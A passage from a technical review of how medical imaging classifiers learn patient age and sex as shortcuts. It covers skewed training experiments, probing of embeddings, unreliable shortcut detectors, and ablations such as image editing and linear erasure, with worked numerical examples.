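Jabbour and colleagues also tested a correction that leaves the skewed data unchanged. They first trained the whole network on a related diagnosis without skew, pneumonia in the same hospital cohort. Then they froze the encoder and fitted only the last layer to the skewed heart-failure labels. Both diagnoses involve signs such as fluid in the lungs, so an encoder trained for one should be useful for the other, while training on unskewed pneumonia labels does little to encourage features for age or sex. Kirichenko and colleagues studied the reverse, in which the encoder is trained on skewed data and the last layer is retrained on balanced data.

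Before either step, the network was pretrained on all 14 labels of MIMIC and CheXpert. The team compared the full repair with versions that left out parts of it:

| Training procedure | Age skew: AUROC for heart failure | Age skew: AUROC for age | Sex skew: AUROC for heart failure | Sex skew: AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network on skewed data | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| The same, after pretraining on chest X-rays | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
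| Pretraining, then last layer only | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Pretraining, unskewed pneumonia, then last layer only | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

With age skew, the repair raised the AUROC for heart failure from 0.66 to 0.84, a large gain for such a simple method, but the second score fell only from 0.81 to 0.73. With sex skew, the second score fell from 0.92 to 0.84, so the repaired output still ranked women above men most of the time. The last layer was trained on completely skewed labels, and any trace of sex in the embedding helped it fit them.

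Part of the gain also seems to come from the extra X-rays rather than from protecting the encoder. With sex skew, pretraining alone raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.71, and the remaining steps added 0.02. With age skew, the three steps contributed about equally. The intervals on these figures are roughly 0.2 wide, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the differences between them.

Selecting patients to create a skew also changes who is in the training set, which makes different skews hard to compare. To avoid this, the team kept the same patients and added an artificial shortcut by blurring each X-ray with one of two slightly different filters, depending on the diagnosis. When a network could tell the filters apart with an AUROC of only 0.73, the repaired classifier detected heart failure with an AUROC of 0.82, the same as a network trained without skew. When a network could tell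 them apart with an AUROC of 0.98, the repaired classifier reached only 0.69. Networks can identify sex about as easily as the second pair of filters, so the repair is probably least effective for attributes like sex, where developers most need it.

The related diagnosis must also be fairly free of skew for the repair to work. When the team gradually linked pneumonia to the filter too, the repair still worked as long as the link was weak. When the link was strong and the filter was not too hard to detect, performance fell almost to the level of ordinary training.

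### Varying the strength of the link

Testing whether the effect grows with the strength of the link requires partial skews as well as a complete one. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) varied that strength in heart ultrasound videos. Their networks predicted whether a patient's recorded race was white, which these videos reveal poorly if at all, and the confounder was sex or age. With sex as the confounder, a bias of 0.5 meant that half the white patients and half the others were men. At 0.8, 80% of the white patients were men and 80% of the others were women. At 1.0, all the white patients were men and all the others were women. The training set size and training settings stayed the same.

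With the sexes matched, the AUROC for race was 0.57. As the bias increased, it rose towards the networks' AUROC for the confounder itself, which was 0.84 for sex and 0.85 for age. Across all settings, the AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85.

Skewed training data raised the score in the ultrasound experiment but lowered it in the X-ray experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. The difference must lie in the test patients, because a network that predicts race from sex alone can score well only if the two are also correlated in the test set. A shortcut therefore inflates the results when the test data share the skew of the training data, and lowers them when that correlation is absent.

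The expected size of the inflation is easy to calculate. Suppose a network reads sex with an AUROC of A and detects nothing else. If a share b of the white patients are men and the same share of the others are women, its AUROC for race is

0.5 + (2b − 1) × (A − 0.5)

With A = 0.84, this gives 0.50 at a bias of 0.5, 0.70 at 0.8 and 0.84 at 1.0. The measured 0.57 for matched sexes is higher than 0.50, perhaps because other traits still differed between the groups. A simple model given only the patients' other illnesses distinguished white from non-white patients with an AUROC of 0.62.

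This dose-response is stronger evidence than a single comparison between two training sets, because an unnoticed difference could explain one gap but is less likely to grow in step with the skew. When Duffy and colleagues varied the racial mix while training networks to read sex or age, the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 for sex and between 0.80 and 0.84 for age. The networks therefore used sex and age, which are easy to read, as proxies for the barely visible attribute of race, but did not use race as a proxy for sex or age. The theory of simplicity bias would predict this asymmetry, though race in ultrasound is an extreme case because there may be almost nothing to learn besides the proxies.

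### Reversing the link in the test set

In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) built skewed training sets from brain scans in ADNI, a large North American study of Alzheimer's disease. Most scans of people with Alzheimer's came from one sex and most scans of healthy people from the other, and the test sets reversed this pattern. Two kinds of network did markedly worse than on baseline data, in which the training and test sets had the same mix of patients. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and fell for the rare ones, as would be expected if the networks relied on sex. Skewing the data by race had a smaller effect, but ADNI has too few Black participants for the team to create an equally strong skew.

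A test set that reverses the link between sex and diagnosis is harder than one that removes it, because a network that relies on sex is then misled about most patients instead of half of them. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, the baseline network learned to detect fluid around the lungs from CheXpert images in which sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.79 on a test set without the link and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, on one that reversed it. The size of a drop is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of test produced it.

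Achara and colleagues also checked whether the skewed networks relied on the brain regions that reveal sex. They used heat maps to rank the regions by importance for the baseline classifier, the skewed classifier and a classifier trained to recognise sex. Then they compared how the ranks changed from the baseline to each of the other two. In one type of network, the changes had a correlation of 0.85 for one sex-skewed dataset and 0.59 for the other. However, some correlation arises simply because both sets of changes subtract the same baseline ranks. In a permutation test that allowed for this, only the first sex-skewed dataset gave a significant result, in both types of network. The fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the heat maps are.

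### When one sex is merely rarer

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of skewed representation alone in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained networks on chest X-rays of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% came from women. Male and female images included the same number of cases of each of 14 diseases, so sex could not serve as a shortcut for diagnosis. They repeated the experiment 20 times on the NIH collection and confirmed the result on CheXpert.

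Networks did worse on whichever sex was scarce in training. Even when the minority sex made up a quarter of the images, average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than after balanced training. Balancing the sexes did not measurably reduce performance on the majority, since a network trained on half men and half women did about as well on each sex as one trained on that sex alone. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the lower performance on the scarce sex to anatomical differences between male and female images, which make features learned from one sex fit the other less well.

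Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the analysis with one image per patient, because a single patient in the NIH collection can contribute up to 184. The mix of men and women in the training data still mattered, but it often didn't determine which sex the networks did better on. For collapsed lungs in the NIH data, networks did better on men even when all the training images came from women. In CheXpert, the pattern for the same disease was reversed.

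If anatomy were the main cause, the networks should perform worse for the same sex in both collections. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image to test whether the gaps arose because breast tissue obscures the lungs, but the gaps remained. They also trained networks on one collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps for collapsed lungs appeared only on NIH test images, whichever collection the network was trained on. At least some of the gap therefore comes from the test data, where wrong labels could affect the sexes differently.

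Treatment could also affect the results. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), networks were less likely to report a collapsed lung in patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. If drains appeared more often in images of one sex, the networks would seem to detect the disease better in that sex.

Brain scans gave a different result again. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) varied the share of women in ADNI training sets from 0 to 100% while holding the share of people with Alzheimer's disease at 34%. Raising the share of women tended to improve the network's performance for both sexes, but only three of the trends were statistically significant, and all three concerned people with mild cognitive impairment, who were not in the training data. The team suggests that women with Alzheimer's may be more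 useful training examples because the disease progresses differently in them. In a parallel experiment on age, raising the share of young patients tended to improve performance for young patients and reduce it for old ones, but most of those trends were not significant.

The same study compared the network with a logistic regression that used only age and three brain volumes. The mix of men and women in the training data had no significant effect on the regression, which also outperformed the network. The regression's features were fixed in advance, whereas the network had to learn its own from a few hundred scans. This suggests that the encoder is the part that adapts to the majority, although a model with four inputs is also generally less sensitive to its training data.

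In skin images, the mix of training patients seems to affect the sex gap more than the age gap. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained networks on seven mixes of men and women and three mixes of ages, with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. An ordinary network did better on men when men were the majority. It did better on women only when the training set contained no men. The age gap hardly depended on the mix. AUROC was highest for patients up to 50 and lowest for those over 80, even when most of the training patients were old. The team suspects that wrinkles and pigment changes hide the signs of cancer in older skin. The study used five runs per mix and no significance tests, so the smaller differences deserve little weight.

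An earlier study of images from the same archive is hard to reconcile with that explanation. In *Risk of Training Diagnostic Algorithms on Data with Demographic Bias*, Abbasi-Sureshjani, Raumanns and colleagues (2020) found that a melanoma classifier had an AUROC of 0.84 for patients aged 60 and over and 0.76 for younger ones. Its AUROC was 0.90 for women and 0.76 for men, although the training set had 858 women and 886 men. Nearly equal numbers therefore don't guarantee equal performance, and even the direction of an age gap can change with the choice of images and diagnoses.

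### From extreme skews to milder ones

Age and sex are usually much more weakly linked to the diagnosis within a single hospital's data than in the experiments on association skew. Jabbour and colleagues report that in MIMIC and CheXpert, the highest correlation between age and any label is 0.24, for fluid around the lungs, and no label's correlation with sex exceeds 0.07 in absolute value. If half the patients were sick and half were old, a correlation of 0.24 would mean that 62% of patients were either old and sick or young and healthy. Learning a patient's age would then multiply or divide the odds of disease by only 1.6, compared with 3 for the lesion sign in the thousand-patient example.

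Merged datasets can come much closer to the complete skew tested in the experiments. Those results apply fairly directly to collections such as the one that combined X-rays of healthy children with X-rays of adult COVID-19 patients.

There is less evidence about intermediate levels of skew. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* varied the share of one sex that had fluid around the lungs in a training set of chest X-rays, then tested on patients for whom the link between sex and fluid was strongly reversed. Several corrections already improved the AUROC when that share was between 70 and 85%, which suggests that the uncorrected network was relying on sex. But with an artificial shortcut in images of handwritten digits, corrections made little difference up to 85%. The X-ray result may overstate the danger for ordinary classifiers, because this network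 was also trained to predict sex and the reversed test magnifies even a slight reliance on sex.

The harm from skewed training data need not be proportional to the skew, so scaling down the harm from a complete skew is not a reliable way to estimate the harm from a partial one. Kirichenko and colleagues found that even a few exceptions can be enough for an encoder to learn a difficult feature.

A mild skew can also make a classifier use age without changing its AUROC for disease. Suppose that age agrees with the diagnosis in 62% of the thousand patients and the lesion sign is as informative as before. On a test set with no link between age and diagnosis, the best classifier for those patients has an AUROC of 0.75 for disease, the same as one that ignores age. But its AUROC for age is also 0.75, when it should be 0.5. Among patients with the sign, the classifier gives older ones an 83% probability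 of disease and younger ones 65%, so a clinic that set its threshold at 70% would miss every younger case.

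## Measurements of age and sex in the embeddings of trained models

Hospitals and researchers who obtain a trained classifier usually can't retrain it on a different mix of patients. They can still pass images through it, save the embeddings and test whether age or sex can be predicted from them. The usual test is to train a small model, called a probe, to make that prediction from the frozen embeddings.

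### How to build a probe

To build a probe, researchers freeze the encoder's weights, set aside the diagnostic head, and save the embedding of every image. They then train a new model to predict the patient's recorded age or sex from the embedding. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression, which has the same form as the simplest diagnostic head. They fitted the weights on one set of patients, used a second set to decide how strongly to penalise large weights, and scored the probe on a third.

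The probe must be tested on new patients because each embedding contains so many numbers. In the MIMIC sample used in *ShortKit-ML*, one encoder turned each of 1,491 X-rays into 768 numbers. If those X-rays were divided into two groups at random, a linear rule could separate the groups perfectly about nine times in ten. A perfect score on the images used for fitting would therefore not show that the embeddings encode age or sex.

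All images of a patient also have to stay on the same side of the split. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) took each brain scan in a dataset of 69 people and searched for the scan with the most similar embedding. With four of the five encoders they tested, at least 97% of these matches came from the same person. A probe trained on one scan of a patient could therefore recognise the patient in another scan instead of detecting the patient's sex.

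A probe for age can score above the chance AUROC of 0.5 even when the embedding contains no trace of ageing itself. Suppose an encoder trained on the thousand patients represented only the lesion sign. The sign appears in 325 of the 500 older patients and 175 of the 500 younger ones, so the probe would score 0.65. Among the sick patients alone, the sign is equally common in both age groups, so the probe would score 0.5. Probing within each diagnosis is a simple way to remove this effect.

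Probes can also be usefully compared with a network trained to predict age or sex, which indicates how much information about them the images contain. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) compared probes on disease classifiers with a network trained to predict disease, sex and race together in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. The probes' AUROC for sex was on average about 0.07 lower than the network's. The disease classifiers had evidently kept most of the information about sex, though not all of it in a form that a linear probe could use.

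They also probed encoders that could not have learned sex as a shortcut, including one trained only on the everyday photographs in ImageNet and another trained to detect disease from X-rays of men alone. On CheXpert, the probe's AUROC for sex exceeded 0.90 for both, as it did for the classifier trained on all patients. The probe did well even on an encoder with random weights. The sexes differ so much in chest X-rays that almost any rich description of the image will preserve the difference.

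A high probe score is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that a classifier uses sex. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but has an unknown false-alarm rate. The claim that it never misses a case is easy to justify for a linear head. If the head's output ranked women above men, a linear probe could use the same weights and do at least as well. A well-fitted probe that scores no better than chance therefore rules out this kind of reliance.

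### Linear and non-linear probes

A linear probe can detect an attribute only if some weighted sum of the embedding's numbers differs between the groups. For example, two of the numbers might have the same sign in women and opposite signs in men. If all four combinations of signs are equally common, no weighted sum of the two numbers separates the sexes, and a linear probe scores 0.5. A non-linear probe, such as a small neural network or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), can classify everyone correctly based on whether the signs match.

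Most diagnostic heads are linear, so a linear probe shows what information such a head could use without any change to the encoder. A non-linear probe shows what would become available with more layers or a retrained encoder. Its results are harder to interpret because a flexible probe does more of the computation itself. A network trained to predict sex from raw pixels is, in effect, a powerful probe on the image.

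A non-linear probe can recover a patient's sex from an embedding even when a linear probe cannot. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, fitted linear probes to several frozen encoders and obtained an average AUROC of 0.942 for sex. They then subtracted from the embedding the part that a linear rule could predict from the patient's sex. A small neural network could still recover sex from what remained, with an AUROC of 0.97. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) also reports that non-linear probes recovered some demographic information from chest X-ray embeddings after linear removal.

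Age is a number, so a probe can also estimate it directly. Kim and colleagues' linear probes explained 55.5% of the variance in age. Since the patients' ages had a standard deviation of 19.5 years, the typical error would be about 13 years. Yang, Pan and colleagues' purpose-built network was off by 2.1 years, although it estimated the ages of healthy people, which is easier. The encoders seem to preserve age coarsely in linear form, but well enough to separate most 30-year-olds from most 80-year-olds.

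### Readable age and unequal errors

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether classifiers whose embeddings reveal more about an attribute also make more unequal errors. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC, one for each combination of four tasks, four attributes, six training algorithms, 12 settings and three random starts. The tasks were to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart and "No Finding", the label for a normal X-ray. The attributes were age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. One algorithm was ordinary training and the other five were possible corrections.

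They fitted a probe to each network's embedding and calculated the network's fairness gap. They compared rates of missed cases for the three diseases and false-positive rates for "No Finding", because a false positive there means calling a sick patient healthy. After ordinary training, the probes could predict every attribute well from the embeddings. The fairness gaps were especially large for age, at up to 30 percentage points.

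The probe's AUROC for age correlated with the age gap at 0.82 for "No Finding" and 0.81 for an enlarged heart. The corresponding correlation for sex was 0.59 for collapsed lungs. A correlation of 0.82 means that differences in the probe's AUROC account for about two thirds of the variation in the age gap across networks.

This is the best-known evidence linking embeddings to unequal errors, but it is narrower than one would expect from the number of networks. The 0.82 correlation has a p-value of 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to about 30 data points. Yang, Zhang and colleagues give figures for only five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute.

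The correlation doesn't establish a cause either. A training setting might preserve more information about age and separately widen the gap, for example by fitting the majority of patients too closely. The researchers themselves point out that a network can encode an attribute without using it for its predictions.

The probe may still help developers choose between networks. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested networks on patients from datasets not used in training, for 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the network whose embedding revealed least about the attribute led to smaller gaps in these tests, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap on MIMIC. They report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³. No comparison of 42 results could produce a value that small, so the test seems to have treated 1,000 computer-generated resamples as independent evidence. The direction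 of the result is credible, but the result is much less certain than the p-value implies.

### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large network pretrained on a broad collection of data so that developers can adapt it to many tasks. They often freeze it and train only a small head for each new diagnosis, so any information about age or sex in its embedding is available to every head.

*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey so far, covering 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients of one New York health system. A frozen foundation model converted each small tile of a slide into 384 numbers, and a non-linear model learned which tiles to weigh most heavily when predicting sex or age group. The mean AUROC was 0.828 for sex across 19 organs and 0.733 for age group across 25.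 The age figure averages six tasks, each separating one age band from all the others, so it isn't comparable with an AUROC for distinguishing old patients from young ones.

The AUROC for sex was 0.970 in stomach tissue and 0.594 in the pancreas, while the AUROC for age group ranged from 0.882 in the breast to 0.545 in the pancreas. Because organs differed so widely, the average is a poor estimate of how much age or sex information a classifier for a particular organ could use.

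Balancing the sexes or age groups during training barely changed the averages, which fell to 0.822 and 0.726. This balancing addresses uneven representation but doesn't show whether the model inferred age from the disease. Chen and colleagues tested that by grouping specimens with similar written diagnoses and calculating the AUROC within each group. Patients aged 20 to 34, for example, made up 30% of the cases in the breast group dominated by fibroadenoma, a benign lump, but only 10% of all breast cases. Even so, grouping by diagnosis lowered the AUROC for age in breast tissue only from 0.882 to 0.874. Across all organs, the average drop was 0.022 for age and 0.010 for sex, so the mix of diagnoses, as far as the written diagnoses capture it, explains little of the result.

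Another reason the age figures may be slightly too high is that the team split the age data by case, so two biopsies from one patient could fall on opposite sides of the split. For sex, the team kept all of a patient's slides on the same side. Bajar and colleagues' matching results show why this difference matters, though the effect is probably limited here because there were only about 1.3 cases per patient.

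For brain scans, Bajar and colleagues fitted random forests to the embeddings of five frozen encoders. They tested sex but not age, and report balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of men and of women classified correctly:

| Encoder | Pretraining images | OASIS-2, 150 people | MIRIAD, 69 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | Brain scans | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | Brain scans | 70.1% | 77.9% |
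| DINO-ViT | Everyday photographs | 78.9% | 87.2% |
| SAM-Med3D | Scans of many organs | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | Brain scans | 90.9% | 95.5% |

An encoder trained only on photographs did better than two trained on brain scans, which fits Glocker and colleagues' result with ImageNet. AnatCL had the lowest scores for sex but was best at matching scans of the same person in both datasets. An embedding can therefore distinguish individuals almost perfectly even when a probe fitted to a few dozen people detects sex only moderately well. With samples this small, a low score could reflect too little training data for the probe as much as too little information in the embedding.

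Doctors can't be expected to notice this information in the images. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a linear probe on a frozen model identified sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays better than three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience.

### Detectors that always raise an alarm

*ShortKit-ML* combines more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts and counts how many flag one. It benchmarks 13 that need only the embedding, the diagnoses and the attribute. These include probes, clustering methods and comparisons of predictions between groups.

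The team first tested 12 of the 13 detectors on artificial embeddings made of random numbers, some of which differed between two groups by a known amount. When the difference was zero, and there was no shortcut to find, three detectors still reported one every time. The first looks for a main axis of difference between the groups, the second looks for a small subset of numbers that is enough for a prediction, and the third, demographic parity, compares how often each group receives a positive prediction. Four other detectors never reported a shortcut, however large the difference was.

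Requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms. It also excluded the weakest planted shortcut, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which only five flagged.

The three unreliable detectors account for much of the apparent agreement on real X-rays. In CheXpert, six or seven of the 13 detectors flagged age, depending on the encoder, but without the unreliable three, only three or four of ten did. In MIMIC, with the X-ray encoder RAD-DINO, five of the 13 flagged age, but only two of the remaining ten did. One of those two also gave false alarms on all the random embeddings with 512 numbers (RAD-DINO's have 768), which leaves only one detector, a clustering method.

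The detectors also don't distinguish well between attributes. For every encoder, exactly the same detectors flagged age and race, which the team attributes to fixed thresholds that hide differences in strength. The linear probes flagged sex for most encoders but never age or race, and the team concludes that race must be encoded less linearly. Kim and colleagues' results make this doubtful, since their linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.83 for distinguishing Black from white patients and recovered much of the variation in age. A strict threshold and samples of at most 2,000 X-rays seem a more likely explanation. The number of detectors that flag an attribute is useful for deciding what to examine next, but a probe's score on new patients is more informative than whether it passed the threshold.

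### What it means for age or sex to dominate

An AUROC of 0.94 for sex measures only how well the sexes separate along the best direction in the embedding. It does not show that sex dominates the embedding, because other directions may contain far more variation. Dominance can mean that an attribute accounts for a large share of the embedding's variance, that it appears among the leading directions, or that it strongly influences the diagnosis.

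Sex can account for a tiny share of an embedding's variance even when a probe predicts it very well. If two groups of equal size have normally distributed values on one number, with means d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and group membership accounts for d²/(d² + 4) of that number's variance. An AUROC of 0.942 requires d to be about 2.2, so sex would account for about 55% of the variance in that number. If the embedding has 1,024 unrelated numbers with equal variance and sex affects only this one, sex accounts for about 0.05% of the total variance.

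Real embeddings concentrate their variance in fewer directions. Kim and colleagues estimated the effective number of directions at 5.6 to 109 across six encoders. In the same simplified calculation, sex would account for 10% of the variance with 5.6 directions and 0.5% with 109. Their 55.5% for age is instead the share of the variation in age that the embedding predicts, which could be high even if age accounted for very little of the variation in the embedding.

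Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Glocker and colleagues applied it to their CheXpert disease classifier, using a test set resampled to remove differences between racial groups in age and disease. Men and women did not differ significantly along any of the first four directions, although a probe could separate them with an AUROC above 0.90. In the network trained to predict sex and race as well as disease, sex became the main source of variation along the first direction, while disease was clearest along the second.

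Foundation models can differ from ordinary classifiers in how their embeddings encode sex. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined a model pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Men and women differed significantly along all four leading directions of its embedding. The first three directions explained 37% of the variance, compared with 53% in the ordinary classifier, which suggests that the foundation model's embedding contains more information unrelated to the diseases. Classifier heads trained on this embedding were 6.8 to 7.8% worse at recognising normal X-rays in women than their average across patient groups. A significant difference can still be small, so these tests show that sex is present in the leading directions but not that it outweighs disease there.

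A feature's influence on the diagnosis depends on the head as well as the embedding. In the example of the thousand patients, the head gives age a weight of ln 4 and the lesion sign a weight of ln 3. On test patients drawn equally from every cell, age and the sign are unrelated, so the variance of the head's sum is (ln 4)² + (ln 3)² ≈ 3.13, of which age contributes 61%. If age had matched the diagnosis in only 62% of the training patients, its weight would be about 0.49 and its contribution 17%. The embedding is identical in both cases, so they can't be distinguished by measuring it alone.

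Adding 1,022 unrelated numbers that the head doesn't use to the embedding would reduce age's share of the embedding's variance to 0.1%, but age would still contribute 61% of the variance in the output. An attribute can also account for much of the variance in the embedding and have little effect on the output. In Glocker and colleagues' network trained on sex, race and disease, sex was the largest source of variation in the embedding, but the disease outputs for men and women looked similar. Kim and colleagues found that removing the linear information about sex hardly affected disease detection, while removing age had a larger effect.

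For a finished classifier, influence on the output is the meaning that matters to patients. The other two meanings matter more to someone about to train a new head, because gradient descent learns fastest along directions with large variance, and a penalty on large weights also favours those directions.

Age is harder to interpret than sex because it is more closely linked to disease. In Glocker and colleagues' disease classifier, younger patients clustered together in both the embedding and the outputs, close to the patients with normal X-rays. A network that relied on age would produce this pattern, but so would one that detected only disease, since younger patients have less of it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to change the information about age and see whether the diagnosis changes.

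## Ablation experiments: whether the diagnosis depends on age or sex

An ablation removes or weakens one source of information to see whether the predictions change. Removing age should change the diagnoses if the classifier relies on it, but should change little if the embedding contains age and the classifier doesn't use it. Researchers can intervene at four points between the patient and the diagnosis.

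| What they change | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded age and sex | Leave them out of the inputs, or shuffle them between patients | The image may reveal them anyway |
| Image | Edit or distort it so that age or sex is harder to read | The edit may damage signs of disease |
| Embedding | Subtract the part that reveals age or sex, then refit the head | Non-linear traces remain, and some of the disease signal can go too |
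| Training signal | Push the encoder to keep more or less age or sex, and retrain | The result describes a family of retrained networks rather than one finished model |

### Leaving out the recorded age and sex

Some classifiers take the patient's age and sex as extra inputs, which are easy to leave out. In *Deep learning-based prediction of cervical canal stenosis from mid-sagittal T2-weighted MRI*, Rhee, Park and colleagues (2025) trained four image networks to detect a narrowed spinal canal in the neck and combined the networks' probabilities in a logistic regression. On 765 test patients, the AUROC was 0.95 whether the regression also included age, sex, both or neither.

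Age and sex were both associated with the diagnosis in this dataset. Patients with a narrowed canal were 60 years old on average and 57% were men, while the other patients were 51 on average and 41% were men. If ages were normally distributed, age alone would predict the diagnosis with an AUROC of about 0.68.

The image networks may rely heavily on age as it appears in the image even if adding the recorded age leaves their AUROC unchanged. In the thousand-patient example, suppose a network has learned to use both age and the lesion sign, which gives it an AUROC of 0.88. Adding the recorded age doesn't change this, because the network's output already includes age. If the network had learned only the sign, adding age would raise the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.88.

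Another explanation, which is innocent and seems likely here, is that age adds nothing once the canal itself is visible, because a specialist graded the narrowing from the same scans. The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations. It would be more informative to check whether the networks' probabilities rise with age among patients with the same grade.

If a model takes recorded age as an input, shuffling the ages between test patients shows how much the trained model uses that input. Retraining without recorded age is a different test, because the new model can learn a substitute from the image. A small loss of accuracy after retraining may therefore only mean that the substitute is good.

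### Editing the image

Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, tried to remove age and sex from the image itself. They trained a generator to redraw chest X-rays at a chosen strength, where 0 leaves the image unchanged and 1 changes it to the opposite sex or age group. A strength of 0.5 should give a neutral image. The loss penalised the generator for changing the image too much, missing the requested sex or age group, and producing images that a second network could recognise as fakes.

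At the neutral setting, a separate network's AUROC for sex fell from 0.997 to 0.832, and its AUROC for age (under 60, or 60 and over) fell from 0.941 to 0.801. Diagnostic networks trained on the edited images did somewhat worse, with an average AUROC over 15 findings of 0.776 after editing for sex and 0.762 after editing for age, compared with 0.802 for the original images. The median AUROC gap between age groups barely changed, from 0.052 to 0.053. Since the separate network could still predict age fairly well, these results don't show that the diagnosis was independent of age.

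The paper mistakenly interprets the AUROC of 0.016 for sex at full strength as almost complete removal. A score of 0.016 means that the network classifies nearly every woman as a man and nearly every man as a woman, so reversing its predictions would give 0.984. The edited images therefore reveal sex as clearly as before, but with the labels swapped.

The team also trained an older type of generator. At the neutral setting, sex could still be predicted with an AUROC of 0.996, but the diagnostic network scored 0.493, no better than guessing. The editing had ruined the diagnosis without removing sex. The gap between age groups fell to 0.019 because a classifier that guesses does equally badly for everyone. A drop in accuracy or a smaller gap is therefore evidence of a shortcut only if the edit removed the attribute and left the disease visible.

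A cruder method is to distort the images. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated, sheared, shrank and warped chest X-rays at random. Networks trained on the distorted images were worse at recognising age, with the AUROC for patients under 40 falling from 0.965 to 0.843. For sex, it fell only from 0.992 to 0.986. The gap in diagnostic error rates between the sexes still shrank by 22%, from 0.027 to 0.021. The loss of information about sex can hardly explain this, because the networks could still recognise sex almost as well as before. The intervals around both gaps also include zero, so chance alone could explain the change.

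### The geometry of linear erasure

Erasing information from the embedding is more precise, because researchers can calculate the smallest change that hides an attribute from a linear model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) set out the general procedure for language models. Researchers first check that a probe can predict the attribute from the embedding, then remove the directions the probe used and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

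Each patient's embedding is a point in a space with one axis for each number in the embedding. The older and younger patients form two overlapping clouds of points with different centres, and a linear probe uses that difference. If the centres coincided, no linear probe could achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the embedding.

*Null It Out* (2020) does this step by step. It trains a linear classifier to recognise the attribute, flattens the clouds of points along the direction the classifier used, and repeats both steps on what remains until no linear classifier succeeds. *LEACE* (2023) replaces the loop with a single calculation. It rescales the space so that the points spread equally in all directions, removes the direction that separates the groups' centres, and undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction for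 an attribute with two groups, so an embedding of 768 numbers keeps at least 767 dimensions.

If the attribute z is known for every patient, the erased embedding is

x′ = x − (covariance of x and z ÷ variance of z) × (z − average of z)

The age-adjusted embedding is the part of the original embedding that a linear regression on age can't predict, shifted to keep the original average. Kim and colleagues subtract sex using nearly the same formula.

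Suppose each of the thousand patients is embedded as just two numbers, a for age and s for the lesion sign. The older group's centre is at (1, 0.3) and the younger group's is at (−1, −0.3). The centres differ in s because older patients are more often sick and so more often have the sign. Erasing age therefore sets a to zero but also changes s to s − 0.3a. For patients with the sign, who started with s = 1, s is now 0.7 if they are older and 1.3 if they are younger.

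This lowers the AUROC for disease among the thousand patients from 0.88 to 0.64. The sign alone would give 0.75, so nearly half of the loss comes from damage to the sign rather than from the absence of age. Age also remains slightly readable, because the remaining number ranks an older patient above a younger one 42% of the time instead of 50%, even though the centres now coincide. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the general point that equal centres don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5.

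The paper contrasts this global erasure with erasure within each diagnosis, where the sign is equally common in both age groups, so the centres differ only in a. Erasing that difference leaves s unchanged and gives the expected AUROC of 0.75.

### Why some trace of age should remain

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good embedding will reveal age or sex whenever the disease is more common in one group, because signs of the disease are then more common in that group too.

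Removing every trace of age from a classifier's predictions can increase its errors. If a classifier flags the same share of patients in two groups, its error rates in those groups must add up to at least the difference in disease rates. In the thousand-patient example, 80% of older patients and 20% of younger ones are sick, so the error rates must add up to at least 60 percentage points. A classifier that uses only the lesion sign is wrong for 25% of each group, a total of 50 points. It flags 65% of older patients and 35% of younger ones, even though it ignores age. Forcing these shares to be equal would cause more errors than ignoring age does.

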